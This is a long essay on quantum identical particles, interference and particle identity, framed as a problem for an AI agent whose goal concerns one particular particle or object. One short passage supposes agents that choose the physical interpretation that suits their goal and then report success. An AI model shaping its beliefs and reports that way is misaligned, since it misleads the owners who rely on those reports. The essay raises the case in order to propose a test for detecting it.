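Someone could want a photon because it came from the Sun. Before the beam splitter, an agent could respect that wish by taking the photon from the fibre that carries it. If the two photons match in every property and leave the beam splitter on the same side, the agent knows that one of them is the Sun's photon, but nothing about either photon makes it the one from the Sun.

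Fermions are harder to work with. According to Physics World's *Fermion first for quantum interference* (1998), Yoshihisa Yamamoto of Stanford University and colleagues were the first to measure two-particle interference in colliding fermions. In *Multiple scattering dynamics of fermions at an isolated p-wave resonance* (2016), Thomas, Roberts and colleagues tested the prediction for 90 degrees by colliding ultracold clouds of potassium-40 atoms, which are fermions. At low collision energies the atoms scattered in a dumb-bell shape, and none came out at 90 degrees. At higher energies the pattern changed because some atoms scattered more than once.

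### One extra neutron

*Test of quantum effect on elastic-scattering cross section of identical particles*, by Okamura, Itakura and colleagues, reports an experiment at Kobe University that shows how a permanent label on one of two nearly identical particles affects their scattering. The team fired carbon nuclei at a carbon-12 target with energies of up to 4.8 or 6.0 million electronvolts. Some of the nuclei were carbon-12, identical to those in the target, and others were carbon-13, which is labeled by its one extra neutron. A silicon detector counted the scattered particles at angles from 16 to 60 degrees.

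The carbon-13 nuclei followed the Rutherford formula, which describes how two charged particles repel each other and gives a smooth curve. For carbon-12 on carbon-12, the number of scattered particles rose and fell markedly as the angle changed, although the charges were the same in both cases.

*Fully damped Mott oscillations in sub-barrier elastic scattering of identical heavy ions* (2014) explains the ripples. As the scattering angle θ changes, the amplitude's length changes slowly, but its direction can turn quickly. When two identical nuclei scatter and one lands in a detector at θ, either one nucleus was deflected through θ or the other was deflected through 180° − θ. The amplitudes for these two histories point the same way at some angles and opposite ways at others, so they alternately reinforce and cancel. For carbon-13 on carbon-12, the two histories end with different nuclei in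 the detector, so they cannot interfere.

*Visualizing quantum coherence and decoherence in nuclear reactions* (2023) reports that the same formula also closely matches measurements of oxygen-16 scattering off oxygen-16 at 8.8 million electronvolts. At higher energies, nuclear forces begin to affect the scattering, so a formula based only on electric repulsion is no longer accurate. *Towards a microscopic description of 12C+12C fusion at stellar energies* (2026) finds that this happens for carbon-12 as the energy rises from 6 to 10 million electronvolts. A calculation that includes the nuclear forces reproduces the measured ripples.

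However, the absence of ripples does not prove that particles are distinguishable. Okamura and colleagues also fired protons at protons, which are identical, and saw no similar pattern. They attribute this to a small Sommerfeld parameter, which measures the strength of the electric repulsion relative to the particles' speed. *Fully damped Mott oscillations in sub-barrier elastic scattering of identical heavy ions* reports that the pattern for identical nuclei can also become smooth at one particular value of this parameter. To find out whether two particles can be told apart, a designer should therefore check their properties rather than rely on the shape of a single curve.

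### Why the expected utility is undefined

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the particle from A reached C and 0 otherwise. The particles are bosons that have passed close to each other, as described in the table, and there is now one at each detector. To calculate its expected utility, the agent needs the probability that each particle kept its track.

The total rate is 1.00, of which 0.81 comes from a alone and 0.01 from b alone. The other 0.18 is the interference term, which belongs to neither history because it contains both amplitudes and would vanish if either were zero. To get a probability for "the particle from A reached C", the agent would have to divide the 0.18 between the two histories. The next table shows three ways of doing so, for bosons and for fermions. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from the physics literature.

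| How to divide the interference term | "Kept its track", bosons | "Kept its track", fermions |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 0.81 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half to each history | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| All to the exchange | 0.81 | 1.27 |

For fermions, the second and third methods give "probabilities" greater than 1, offset by negative ones for the exchange. For bosons, all three methods give valid probabilities, but the values differ.

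The first method's answer, 0.99, is the right probability for a different experiment, in which something records which way each particle went. The total rate in that experiment is 0.82, not 1.00 or 0.64. Because the first method never produces nonsense when there is a result to explain, an agent may still decide to use 0.99, but it would be choosing what to value rather than discovering where the particle went.

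Bosons at a balanced beam splitter are a partial exception. They always leave together, so either both reached C or neither did, and "the particle from A reached C" has probability ½. The problem is worst for fermions in the same spin state, which always leave separately. The two histories each contribute ¼ to the probability of that outcome, and interference contributes the remaining ½.

More evidence would not help either. Security footage of the storeroom could show what the cleaner did without changing it. But if an experimenter adds a device that records which way each photon goes at a beam splitter, the chance of finding one photon in each output rises from 0 to ½, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without the device. An agent that requires a record can get a well-defined expected utility only by changing the experiment.

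A count-based utility function avoids this difficulty because "one particle at each detector" is a result with a definite probability. The designer must still use the new probabilities. An agent that receives utility 1 only for this result at the beam splitter would expect a utility of ½ with distinguishable particles, 0 with photons and 1 with fermions in the same spin state, even though its goal is worded the same way in each case.

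Mohrhoff calls the difference between the two histories a distinction "that Nature doesn't make". *Quantum Mechanics and the Cookie Cutter Paradigm* adds that the distinction is real if something indicates which history took place, for example because the particles are of different types. *The Physics Behind Symmetrization* argues instead that the two assignments of labels correspond to two distinct physical processes. A theory such as Bohmian mechanics, which gives every particle a definite path, could supply the missing probability, but standard quantum theory does not.

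Mohrhoff concludes that neither of the particles that enter a collision is identical with either of those that come out. On his view, an instruction to preserve the particle from A would have a definite value of 0 after every such collision. Other philosophers draw the weaker conclusion that there is no fact about which outgoing particle is the old one, which leaves the instruction without a value.

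### An electron goes in and an electron comes out

A well-known example of this weaker conclusion comes from the philosopher E. J. Lowe, whom Goyal quotes. A helium ion with one electron captures a free electron, a, and becomes an atom with two. The atom later releases one electron, b. Lowe thinks there would be no fact of the matter about whether b is the same electron as a.

Goyal agrees. The free electron a is isolated before the capture, and so is the electron b that comes out later. Each can have a label, and a detector could follow either for some distance. But a model with two separate, persisting electrons inside the atom can't fully explain helium's behaviour, including the light it emits and absorbs. Goyal therefore says that the electrons exist only "potentially" inside the atom, which is one of several competing interpretations. The history that would have connected a to b ends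 when the atom captures a.

The owner wanted one particular electron kept in a trap. If a thief had taken it, the agent could search for it, but here the agent may know the whole quantum state and have nothing to search for. Catching b would restore the number of free electrons, but the world model doesn't determine whether that would restore the owner's electron.

The conclusion depends on the electrons' spins and on how much the electrons overlap. Goyal's exception for opposite spins applies here too. If the two electrons had different spins, and nothing inside the atom disturbed them, b's spin could identify it. An owner who cared enough could also keep b well away from other electrons. Two electrons in separate hydrogen atoms under ordinary conditions overlap so little that physicists treat them as separate systems, while the two in a helium atom overlap too much for that.

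### Identity by degrees

Physicists cannot draw a sharp line between these cases, because the overlap between two electrons never falls exactly to zero. Goyal concludes that particles can gradually lose their identity. If two electrons approach each other in a bubble chamber with a small but real chance of an exchange, each keeps its identity only partly. He suggests using the sizes of a and b to measure how much of their identity survives.

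He does not settle on a formula, and the choice matters. One could compare the exchange with the total for distinguishable particles, |b|²/(|a|² + |b|²). In the close pass this is 0.01/0.82, so the particles would have lost about 1 per cent of their identity. Or one could use the size of the interference term, 2|ab|/(|a|² + |b|²), which gives 0.18/0.82, or about 22 per cent. Both measures are zero when an exchange is impossible. When the amplitudes are equal, the first is ½ and the second is 1. (Both formulas are illustrations and not Goyal's.)

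Neither figure is the probability that a particle is the original, even if the particle has kept 78 per cent of its identity by the second measure. It is also not obvious that an owner who values the original at 1 should value this particle at 0.78. That would require a successor rule, because physics can supply the amplitudes but not a way to convert partial identity into value.

A designer can often avoid choosing a measure by checking how much the choice could matter. For bosons in the close pass, the interference term of 0.18 could all go to one history, all to the other, or be split between them, so the "probability" that each particle kept its track lies between 0.81 and 0.99. Suppose the agent can either leave the particles alone or use a procedure that guarantees the right one but lowers utility by 0.3. The guarantee is worth at most 0.19 anywhere in that range, so the agent should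 leave the particles alone. If the relative amplitudes were 0.999 and 0.001, the range would be from about 0.998 to just under 1, and the choice of measure would affect almost no decision. For bosons that scatter at 90 degrees, the range is from ¼ to ¾, and the designer has to ask the owner.

### Which histories have probabilities?

The examples so far suggest that, in general, an agent can assign probabilities to alternative histories when they do not interfere. Robert Griffiths, Roland Omnès, and Murray Gell-Mann with James Hartle developed this idea into an approach known as consistent or decoherent histories. It applies to any set of histories that are mutually exclusive and cover all possibilities, whether or not anyone makes a measurement along the way.

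For each pair of histories h and k, one calculates a number D(h, k), which measures how strongly they interfere. D(h, h) is the candidate for the probability of h. If h and k lead to the same final state with amplitudes a and b, then D(h, k) = ab*. The probability that one or the other occurs is

D(h, h) + D(k, k) + 2Re D(h, k)

Ordinary probabilities have no third term, since the chance that either of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their chances. The basic condition is therefore that Re D(h, k) = 0 for every pair of different histories in the set. Gell-Mann and Hartle usually require the stronger condition D(h, k) = 0, which holds when something in the world keeps a reliable record of which history took place. In practice the condition holds only approximately, and users of the approach accept an interference term that is tiny compared with the probabilities.

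In the close pass, the interference term is 0.18 and the smaller candidate probability is 0.01, so the histories fail by a wide margin. If a device records the particles' paths, the two histories no longer end in the same state, D(h, k) falls to zero, and both get probabilities. Even then, Goyal notes that the usual rules for identical particles allow only measurements that treat the particles alike, so there is no measurement of "the particle from A". The histories must therefore specify where there was a particle at each time, without labels. A designer can carry over a track-based function only if these unlabelled facts together determine a track.

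In a second experiment by Deng and colleagues, whether a photon's history survives depends on what happens after the beam splitter. They gave the sunlight and the quantum dot's light crossed polarisations, say horizontal for the Sun and vertical for the dot, and kept only the cases with one photon in each output. If the experimenters then check which photon is horizontal, they learn which output the Sun's photon took, with a probability of ½ for each. If they instead measure polarisation along a diagonal, the result fits both histories equally well, and the two histories interfere. The measured correlations gave 2.20 ± 0.06 for a quantity that could not exceed 2 if each photon's results were fixed when it left the beam splitter and unaffected by the measurement on the other. So an agent can use polarisation to find out where the Sun's photon went only if the agent leaves that information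 readable.

Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent raised a more serious objection in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (1996). Many sets of histories satisfy the condition, and two such sets are often incompatible, meaning that no larger set that satisfies the condition contains both.

An example due to Yakir Aharonov and Lev Vaidman shows how bad this can be. A single particle starts out spread equally over three boxes, and a later measurement finds it in a particular final state. The amplitudes for reaching that state through the first, second and third boxes are ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. Suppose we ask whether the particle was in the first box or in one of the other two. The amplitude for the first box is ⅓, and the amplitude for the other two together is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0. The two alternatives therefore don't interfere, so the condition is satisfied and the particle was in the first box with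 probability 1. If we instead ask whether it was in the second box or in one of the other two, the same arithmetic gives probability 1 for the second box.

An agent that values having had the particle in the first box would get an expected utility of 1 from the first set of histories. From the second set, it might conclude that the particle was certainly somewhere else. Griffiths prohibits combining conclusions from incompatible sets, so nobody can say that the particle was certainly in both boxes. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to choose a set before it can calculate an expected utility. Dowker and Kent concluded that quantum theory needs another principle to select the right set.

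The designer of a utility function can make part of that selection by specifying in advance which questions about the past the function depends on, and at what times. If the histories that answer those questions interfere, the function has no expected value. If they don't, the agent can use their probabilities, but it should not switch midway to another set of histories because that set gives the history it prefers a higher probability.

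## Whether quantum physics rules out particle identity or leaves it open

When two histories interfere, standard quantum theory gives no probability for "the particle from A reached C". There may be no fact about whether it did, or there may be one that the theory leaves out. Before an agent gives up on an instruction about a particular electron, its designer should check whether the physics requires this or only one interpretation of it does.

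In the 1980s Hans Dehmelt and colleagues kept a single positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, in an electromagnetic trap for three months. Dehmelt named it Priscilla. Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep Priscilla in the trap and would not accept another positron in its place.

### Particles without identity

The philosophers Steven French and Décio Krause named the position that quantum particles are not individuals the "Received View". The main argument for it extends Planck's way of counting units of energy to particles. Two classical particles in two boxes have four equally likely arrangements, so the chance of finding one in each box is ½. Two bosons have three, so the chance is ⅓. Two fermions cannot share a state, so the chance is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains that exchanging the particles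 does not give a new arrangement in either quantum case. Some founders of quantum theory concluded that the particles have no identity to exchange. Hermann Weyl wrote in 1931 that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron".

Ordinary set theory gives every member of a set an identity, so French and Krause use a different theory, in which electrons form "quasi-sets". A quasi-set has a definite number of members but no order, and "x = y" has no meaning if x and y are electrons. One of the theory's theorems is that exchanging an electron in a quasi-set for one from outside it produces a quasi-set indistinguishable from the original. So a utility function that gives indistinguishable collections the same value will not change in value if someone replaces Priscilla with another positron. On the Received View, the owner's instruction reduces to the count-based goal of having one positron in the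 trap.

Dieks (2022), in *Identical Particles in Quantum Mechanics*, objects that this view is unstable. He quotes Francesco Berto's argument that anyone who counts two things is saying that the first is not the second, and that if it makes sense to say they differ, it must also make sense to say they are the same. Dieks also uses an example from Schrödinger. If you pay a one-euro coin into an account that holds €100, the balance becomes €101, but no euro in the account is the one you paid in. Nobody concludes that the account contains 101 euros that lack identity. Dieks thinks that several bosons in the same state are likewise one object with a certain total mass and charge.

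*On the Received View vs. the Alternative View Controversy about Quantum (Non)individuality* (2024), a reply that has not been through peer review, accepts the bank example but argues that quasi-sets describe it well, because they record only a kind and a quantity. It also distinguishes isolating a particle from giving it an identity. A trap isolates Priscilla, but once she leaves it, nobody can pick her out again. On this view she has only a "mock identity", and her name is a temporary convenience.

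Dieks replies that everyday objects don't last forever either, and that we don't deny they have an identity while they exist. This seems right for the owner's purposes, because the instruction concerns the months in the trap and doesn't require anyone to be able to recognise Priscilla after she has mixed with other positrons.

### Two particles, but no way to say which

Two electrons can be in a joint state where their spins are opposite in every direction of measurement, even though neither has a definite spin of its own. Nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two electrons. Philosophers call objects "weakly discernible" if only a relation of this kind distinguishes them. Saunders applied the idea to fermions, and he and F. A. Muller later extended it to bosons, although some details are still in dispute.

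Critics object that the argument is circular, since a relation between two electrons presupposes that there are two. Defenders can answer that neither the electrons nor the relation is more fundamental than the other.

Even if the defenders are right, the agent can't use weak discernibility to decide which electron to keep. The relation is the same in both directions, so it doesn't single out either electron, and it holds at a particular time, so it doesn't connect an electron today with one yesterday. Similarly, if the curator knew only that each stone was a metre from the other, it could infer that there were two stones and follow an instruction to keep both, but it would still need a track from another source to follow "keep the one from day 1".

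### Particles as states

The case against particle identity often relies on the labels in a quantum state. For two electrons with the same spin, one at the South Pole and one at the North Pole, physicists write (leaving out a constant factor):

ψ_S(1)ψ_N(2) − ψ_N(1)ψ_S(2)

The labels 1 and 2 each appear with both poles. If the labels name electrons, there seems to be no answer to which electron is at the South Pole.

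Dieks and Andrea Lubberdink reject what Adam Caulton calls "factorism", the assumption that the labels name particles. They treat the labels as mathematical bookkeeping and identify each particle by its state, so the electron at the South Pole is the one that ψ_S describes. Goyal points out that taking the labels as names gives an odd result for two positrons in separate traps, because the average position of "positron 1" would be midway between the traps. But he doubts that physicists can do without particle labels altogether, because they use the labels to build a first model of the system and to check whether the particles overlap.

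If particles are states, the agent can follow Priscilla as long as Priscilla does not interact with another particle, because their states evolve separately and remain perfectly distinguishable. An interaction can produce a joint state that no longer divides into one-particle states, or merge two bosons into a single object. Dieks says the original particle has then "died". The instruction to keep Priscilla would in that case have the value 0 rather than no value, so the agent would have a clear reason to keep other positrons away from Priscilla.

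The main difficulty is that a single joint state can often be divided into particles in more than one way. For two fermions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, there can be infinitely many incompatible divisions. An example worked out for this report shows how this affects a track. Two electrons with the same spin enter a beam splitter from opposite sides, and C and D are the states of an electron in each output. The states that entered from the left and right become

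u = (C + D)/√2 and v = (C − D)/√2

Let F(x, y) stand for the two-electron state x(1)y(2) − y(1)x(2). Multiplying out the brackets gives

F(u, v) = −F(C, D)

The overall minus sign has no physical effect, so both sides describe the same state. If the particles are u and v, the electron from the left still exists and is spread equally over the two outputs. If the particles are C and D, there is one electron in each output, and neither is a better candidate for the one from the left. An instruction to keep the left-hand electron is therefore satisfied under the first division, but under the second it is unclear whether it is satisfied.

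Physicists usually divide the state by location because it is convenient. Tomasz Bigaj suggests that a particle may exist only relative to a way of dividing the state. Whether or not he is right, the designer has to specify which division the utility function uses.

### Identities that the state does not show

One can also explain the counting argument without giving up identity. Suppose the two particles in the boxes have names, 1 and 2. Quantum theory then allows four independent joint states. In two of them, both particles are in the same box. The other two are the sum and the difference of "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and "2 on the left, 1 on the right". Exchanging the names reverses the sign of the difference and leaves the other three states unchanged.

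Bosons can only be in the three unchanged states and fermions only in the fourth, which gives the observed counts of three and one. The laws of motion never take particles from one group of states to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French used this in 1989 to argue that particles may be individuals that cannot reach some states. Their identity could be primitive, meaning it does not depend on any of their properties.

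Michael Redhead and Paul Teller object that this theory includes possible states that never occur and does not explain why they never occur. Teller contrasts it with statistical mechanics, which can explain why a cold cup of tea never starts to boil by itself. But that explanation also relies on how the universe began, and a defender of primitive identity can say that particles began in the permitted states and have stayed there. The unused states make the theory less economical but don't refute it.

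Primitive identity is surprisingly little help to the agent. Suppose "Priscilla" means particle 1, and there is a second positron in another trap. The joint state links the label 1 equally to both traps. If the agent can save only one trap, particle 1 has a probability of ½ of being in it, whichever trap the agent chooses. The instruction therefore gives no reason to choose either. An instruction to keep "the positron that was in the left trap in January" works better. Whichever label that positron has, it is still in the left trap, as long as the traps have remained isolated. But if the two positrons collide, the theory again gives no probability for which is which. (This comparison is also an illustration.)

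### Continuous paths

Bohmian mechanics could settle the question. It adds point particles to the quantum state, each with a definite position at every moment. The quantum state acts as a "pilot wave" that determines each particle's speed and direction. Together, the wave and the particles' starting positions fix all the paths.

These paths do not meet, even for identical particles. The agent can therefore define a track without naming any particle, by starting at A and following the path to its end. After a collision, "the particle from A" still refers to one definite particle.

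The agent still won't usually know which one, because it doesn't know the exact starting positions. But the standard version of the theory assumes that these positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, so the agent can calculate the probability that a path from A ends at C. This is like the curator's uncertainty about the cleaner, except that no security camera could have filmed the paths without changing them.

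One objection is that a particle's mass and charge seem to belong partly to the wave and not only to the moving point. If so, the path identifies less of the particle than the owner may have had in mind. If two electrons have collided and share a wave, the electron from A is a point with its own past, but some of what makes it an electron may not travel with that point.

In his modal interpretation, Bas van Fraassen suggests that each boson in a shared state is an individual because of its history, but that this history adds nothing to what one can predict. A track-based function could refer to such a history, but the agent could not find out what it was.

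### Parts that do not exist until something divides the whole

Goyal takes a middle position. He distinguishes two old ideas about division. In one, dividing something reveals parts that were already there, and in the other, it helps to create parts that existed only potentially. He thinks isolated particles are actual parts, while the electrons in a helium atom are potential ones. On this view, Priscilla in her trap is an actual particle, so the instruction to keep her has its ordinary meaning.

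Inside the atom, the system as a whole does persist. If an owner wanted two particular electrons, the agent could treat the whole system as what the owner values while the electrons are together, and both electrons as what the owner values if they later separate. It would not need to know which was which, as long as no other electron joined them. This would not help an owner who wanted only one of the two.

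Goyal treats particles only as a way of connecting detections. But to say where and when a detection happened, a physicist needs rulers and clocks that stay the same objects from one measurement to the next. Goyal acknowledges this and leaves open whether the difference between such objects and particles is fundamental or only reflects how people learn about particles. His two models also disagree about what exists between detections. He says neither is completely valid, so an agent that wants to know what is there doesn't get a simple answer.

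### Swapping two helium atoms

*Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the most direct argument that there is nothing to track. It considers teleporting two helium-4 atoms in a balloon into each other's places, without moving them through the space between. Yudkowsky argues that this makes no difference, visible or hidden, because the arrangement afterwards is the very same one, and so the word "swap" does not describe any event.

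One commenter on the post pointed out that the atoms may be moving differently, so exchanging only their positions would make a real change. The argument therefore requires swapping everything about the two atoms. Whether that swap produces a different arrangement depends on whether an arrangement is an ordered list, where (x, y) differs from (y, x), or a set, where {x, y} and {y, x} are the same. The interference between exchanged histories supports treating it as a set, because amplitudes combine only when histories end in the same state.

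The argument is about exchanging two particles without moving either one. Carrying Priscilla to a second trap and bringing back the positron from there would still be a real event. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the balloon can still say that, in that case, the agent failed to keep Priscilla where she was.

Another commenter replied that atoms might have identities that nobody can detect. The commenter argued that quantum theory does not prove that these identities don't exist, even if they have no effect on how atoms move. To conclude that they don't exist, Yudkowsky would also have to assume that everything that exists has effects.

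This reply is correct but limited, because the evidence against identity tags is stronger than a failure to find them. If a tag made the final states physically different, as the extra neutron does in carbon-13, the two histories could not interfere. Experiments show that they do interfere, which rules out tags of that kind and leaves room only for tags that never affect what happens.

Yudkowsky's second argument against these remaining tags would apply even in classical physics. Discussing people's sense that they continue through time, he argues that whatever makes someone talk about this continuity must have physical effects, so the person cannot be talking about a tag that has none. The same reasoning could apply to a positron's owner, who named it Priscilla because of what happened in the laboratory, not because of an undetectable tag. One philosopher who commented on the post disputed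 the assumption that words refer to whatever causes people to say them. But unless the owner says that the hidden tag is what matters, the designer has little reason to read the instruction as referring to it.

Another reply starts from the calculation itself. Physicists add the amplitudes of different histories, and in each history the particle from A has a definite track, so it may seem strange to conclude from the sum that there are no tracks.

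Tracking the actual particle, however, requires saying which history took place. If only one did, it is hard to see why the other should affect the result, as it does when two photons meet at a beam splitter. Bohmian mechanics and some theories in which particles move at random can explain this, but they must let distant particles influence one another or let their random movements match without any further cause. The sum over histories does not by itself justify what these theories add to standard quantum theory.

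On a many-worlds interpretation, both histories are real and lead to the same final state, so each later particle has two predecessors and each earlier one has two successors. The agent has two tracks to follow from each particle rather than none, and needs a successor rule to decide what each later particle is worth. If the owner wanted both particles kept, the agent could again avoid the problem by treating them as a pair.

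### The same predictions with different things to value

Both Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum theory on the Received View predict interference. Suppose that they give the same probability to every observation the agent could make. Call the two world models M₁ and M₂. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change an agent's beliefs, any observation o leaves the odds between them unchanged:

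P(M₁ | o) / P(M₂ | o) = P(M₁) / P(M₂)

The agent then cannot use experiments to decide which model to adopt. But "the electron from A is in the trap" refers to something only in M₁. A designer who chose a world model only for its predictive accuracy would not notice that the choice determined whether the utility function still worked.

Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nick Huggett's argument that the evidence for classical physics does not settle whether particles have identities either. One can describe classical particles by saying which one has which properties, or only by saying how many have each set of properties. This made little difference for a track-based function, because classical particles move along continuous paths, which the agent could follow without deciding whether the particles also had a primitive identity. In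 quantum physics, whether there is a path to follow can depend on the interpretation.

Some philosophers hope that a deeper theory will decide the matter. Quantum field theory allows states with no definite number of particles, which are hard to describe as collections of individuals. Huggett replies that when the number is fixed, the theory's states for other numbers of particles are the unnecessary ones, so the same argument from economy would favour individuals. Structural realists think that objects are not fundamental and that physics describes a structure of laws and symmetries. If they are right, a track-based function about electrons would have to refer to some pattern in that structure. The Stanford entry says it is unclear how much weight each of these considerations should have.

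The agent may have to act before anyone settles the question. Suppose another electron is about to drift into the owner's trap, and a shield would keep it out. Keeping the original electron adds 1 to utility, and using the shield subtracts 0.05. Suppose also that, on the Bohmian model, the original has a 0.9 chance of being the one left in the trap without the shield, and a chance of 1 with it. On the Received View, the shield makes no difference to anything the utility function can refer to. If the owner agrees that this should count as no gain, and the agent gives Bohmian mechanics a probability p, the shield's expected benefit is 0.1p, so using it raises expected utility only if p is more than ½.

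The result changes if the owner thinks of particles as Dieks does. A collision might then end the original electron altogether, and preventing it could be worth up to 1. A free shield is easier to justify. It helps on Dieks's account, on Goyal's and in Bohmian mechanics, and it does no harm on the Received View. The agent can use it without first choosing an interpretation. (The numbers are invented for this example.)

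### May an agent believe the interpretation that suits its goal?

Because no observation favours either model, the weight each one gets depends on the agent's prior probabilities. An agent with a track-based goal might give Bohmian mechanics a higher prior because its utility function would still apply if that model were true. This looks like wishful thinking, since the agent's goal has no bearing on whether electrons have paths.

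The problem is clearer if we add a second agent with the opposite goal. The first agent must preserve a particular electron, and the second must make sure that nobody can ever be said to have kept it. They work in the same laboratory and have the same evidence. If each believes the interpretation that suits its goal, then after a collision the first will believe that electrons have paths and the second will believe that they don't. Each may then report success, even though they disagree about what happened.

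The owner's instruction isn't evidence for tracks either. The owner believed in them but had no special access to the physics.

Treating Bohmian mechanics as a useful way of thinking, without believing it, does not help an agent whose goal concerns what really happened to an electron. Constructive empiricists defend a similar stance. They hold that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things, so different interpretations just show different ways the world could be. But if the electron's path is only a useful fiction, so is the claim that the agent has kept the right electron.

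Values can reasonably play a part in two cases. One is a decision under uncertainty. An agent that gives Bohmian mechanics a probability of 0.1 may use that possibility to choose between two otherwise equally good actions. It hasn't raised the probability to suit its goal, and it would give up less for the shield than an agent that was sure of Bohmian mechanics.

The other case concerns the meaning of the instruction. Dieks and the defenders of the Received View disagree partly about what to call a "particle". *On the Received View vs. the Alternative View Controversy about Quantum (Non)individuality* calls the two positions complementary. It accepts Dieks's approach in laboratory practice, when particles are far enough apart, and prefers the Received View for questions about foundations. The owner can decide that "Priscilla" means the state in the trap for as long as someone can follow it.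 This is a choice about what to value and requires no new belief about physics. A similar choice cannot settle whether Bohmian paths exist, because the theories disagree about that.

A designer can test whether an agent has confused these cases. The agent should state its probability for each interpretation before it works out what the interpretations imply for its goal. The designer can then give a copy of the agent the opposite goal and the same evidence. If the copy assigns a different probability to Bohmian mechanics, the agent's values have influenced its beliefs about physics.

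## Which larger objects keep a traceable history

Suppose a museum's agent must protect an original painting, and electrons have no identity over time in its new world model. The agent reasons that the painting consists of particles, that none of them can be identified as one the painter handled, and that the original therefore no longer exists. It then sees no reason to stop someone from swapping the painting for a replica.

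This reasoning fails because an object can have a track even if its parts don't. A surfer can follow one wave to the beach even though the water in it keeps changing. To find out whether the painting has a track, the agent has to look at how objects of that size behave.

### Why two stones do not interfere

Electrons were a problem because "stayed" and "swapped" ended in exactly the same state, and both had a substantial amplitude. Neither condition holds for the curator's two stones.

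A one-kilogram stone contains more than 10²⁵ atoms. Even a replica that matches it down to the scratches will have some atoms arranged differently inside, so swapping the two stones produces a different state. In the Kobe experiment, one extra neutron was enough to prevent interference, and two stones differ by far more.

The surroundings would also distinguish the histories if the stones were exactly alike. Dieks and Lubberdink (2010), in *How Classical Particles Emerge From the Quantum World*, explain how this gives objects tracks. In quantum theory an object's possible positions form a wave packet. If the packet is narrow, its centre moves almost exactly as a classical particle would. Left alone, however, the packet spreads:

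Δr = √(Δr₀² + (Δp₀t/m)²)

Here Δr₀ is the packet's width at the start, Δp₀ is the spread in its momentum, m is the mass and t is the time. Suppose the packet starts about as wide as an atom, with the smallest spread in momentum that quantum theory allows. After one second, an electron's packet would be almost 600 kilometres wide. The packet of a one-kilogram stone would still be less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide after the present age of the universe. (These figures are illustrations and not Dieks and Lubberdink's.)

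Air molecules and light constantly bounce off a real object such as a stone and carry away information about its position. Dieks and Lubberdink describe this as a continual, approximate measurement of position, which keeps the wave packet narrow. If a cleaner swapped the stones, the light would leave the room in a different pattern, so the histories with and without the swap would not interfere, and each would have an ordinary probability.

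The amplitude for a spontaneous exchange is negligible anyway. As a crude example, suppose each atom in one stone had an amplitude of 0.9 for changing places with its counterpart in the other, though the true amplitude for atoms on separate shelves is far smaller. The amplitude for all of them to change places would be 0.9 multiplied by itself more than 10²⁵ times, which is a decimal point followed by more than 10²³ zeros.

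Location also settles how to divide a state into particles, which was unclear for the two electrons leaving the beam splitter. In *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* (2019), Dieks and Lubberdink count something as a particle only if it occupies its own region, so the only possible division is one electron in each output. Likewise, the contents of the storeroom can be divided in only one way, into one stone on each shelf. When wave packets overlap, as in a helium atom, no division qualifies, and Dieks and Lubberdink don't speak of particles. Where the concept does apply, they hold that identical quantum particles are as distinguishable as classical ones.

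So the agent can keep its instruction about the painting, although on a many-worlds interpretation it may also need a successor rule.

### How far down "the same matter" goes

Some owners care about an object's material as well as the object. The widower may want the very gold that his wife wore. Whether this makes sense depends on which parts of the ring he means.

In a solid, each atom vibrates around a fixed site, and its position among its neighbours works like a label. In a gold ring at room temperature, an atom deep inside a crystal can stay at its site far longer than anyone will own the ring. Wear removes some atoms from the surface, but the rest stay where they were. Some of the ring's electrons, however, move through the whole piece of metal, and their wave packets overlap, so under standard quantum theory there is no fact about which one is which.

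Atomic nuclei make up more than 99.9 per cent of the mass of ordinary matter, so if the nuclei have stayed in place, the widower has almost all of the same matter by weight. He can't have the same electrons, but he probably never had them in mind.

In a liquid, molecules change neighbours within a few trillionths of a second. In water, hydrogen nuclei also pass between molecules, so no molecule keeps the same ones for long. Molecules have separate tracks only if their wave packets are narrow compared with the distance between them. At room temperature, a water molecule's wave packet is typically about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and the molecules are about 0.3 nanometres apart. Each therefore has an approximate track, although nobody could follow it. In liquid helium at 2 degrees above absolute zero, the width is about 0.6 nanometres and the spacing about 0.4, so the packets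 overlap and the atoms can exchange places as electrons do.

| What the owner wants to keep | Can an agent follow it? |
|---|---|
| A plank in a ship, or a grain in a stone | Yes, by its shape and place |
| An atom inside a gold crystal | In principle, by its site in the crystal |
| A molecule in a glass of water | It has an approximate track, but nobody could follow it for long |
| An atom in liquid helium at 2 degrees above absolute zero | No, because the atoms' wave packets overlap |
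| One electron in a molecule | No, except in special cases |

The last two answers assume standard quantum theory rather than Bohmian mechanics.

"The same matter" is therefore an approximate notion that works well for planks and grains. The designer should ask the owner what size of part matters and how much of its material the object may lose. Deciding whether a ship survives the replacement of all its planks requires a separate successor rule.

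### Replacing the matter of a living body

A living body keeps its general form while food, water and air pass through it. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, argues that as the body replaces its matter, a person's egoistic reasons weaken. These are the special reasons each person has to care about their own well-being. In his view, you have hardly any egoistic reason to care what happens to you in a year's time.

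Labukt begins his argument with a truthful demon who will scan you without harming you and build a replica of you on Mars. The demon will then make one of you as happy as possible and the other as unhappy as possible, and you choose which. Labukt thinks you have a clear reason to choose the happy life for the original. In a harsher version, the demon will either torture the replica for a month or torture the original for a week and a stranger for the rest of the month. Labukt would let the replica suffer for the month, which suggests that he has no egoistic concern for it.

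Labukt then moves from replication to ordinary metabolism in small steps. In the first case, a machine pushes your anaesthetised body into acid and builds an exact copy in your bed within a tenth of a second. In the second, it replaces your molecules one at a time, also within a tenth of a second. The philosopher Peter Unger thinks that only the first procedure destroys your egoistic reasons. Labukt doubts this difference, because a machine could also replace the body in two pieces, or in a thousand, and he finds it implausible that a small change in the size of the pieces could matter so much. And if replacing every molecule is bad for you, replacing a random 99.9 per cent of them can hardly be much better.

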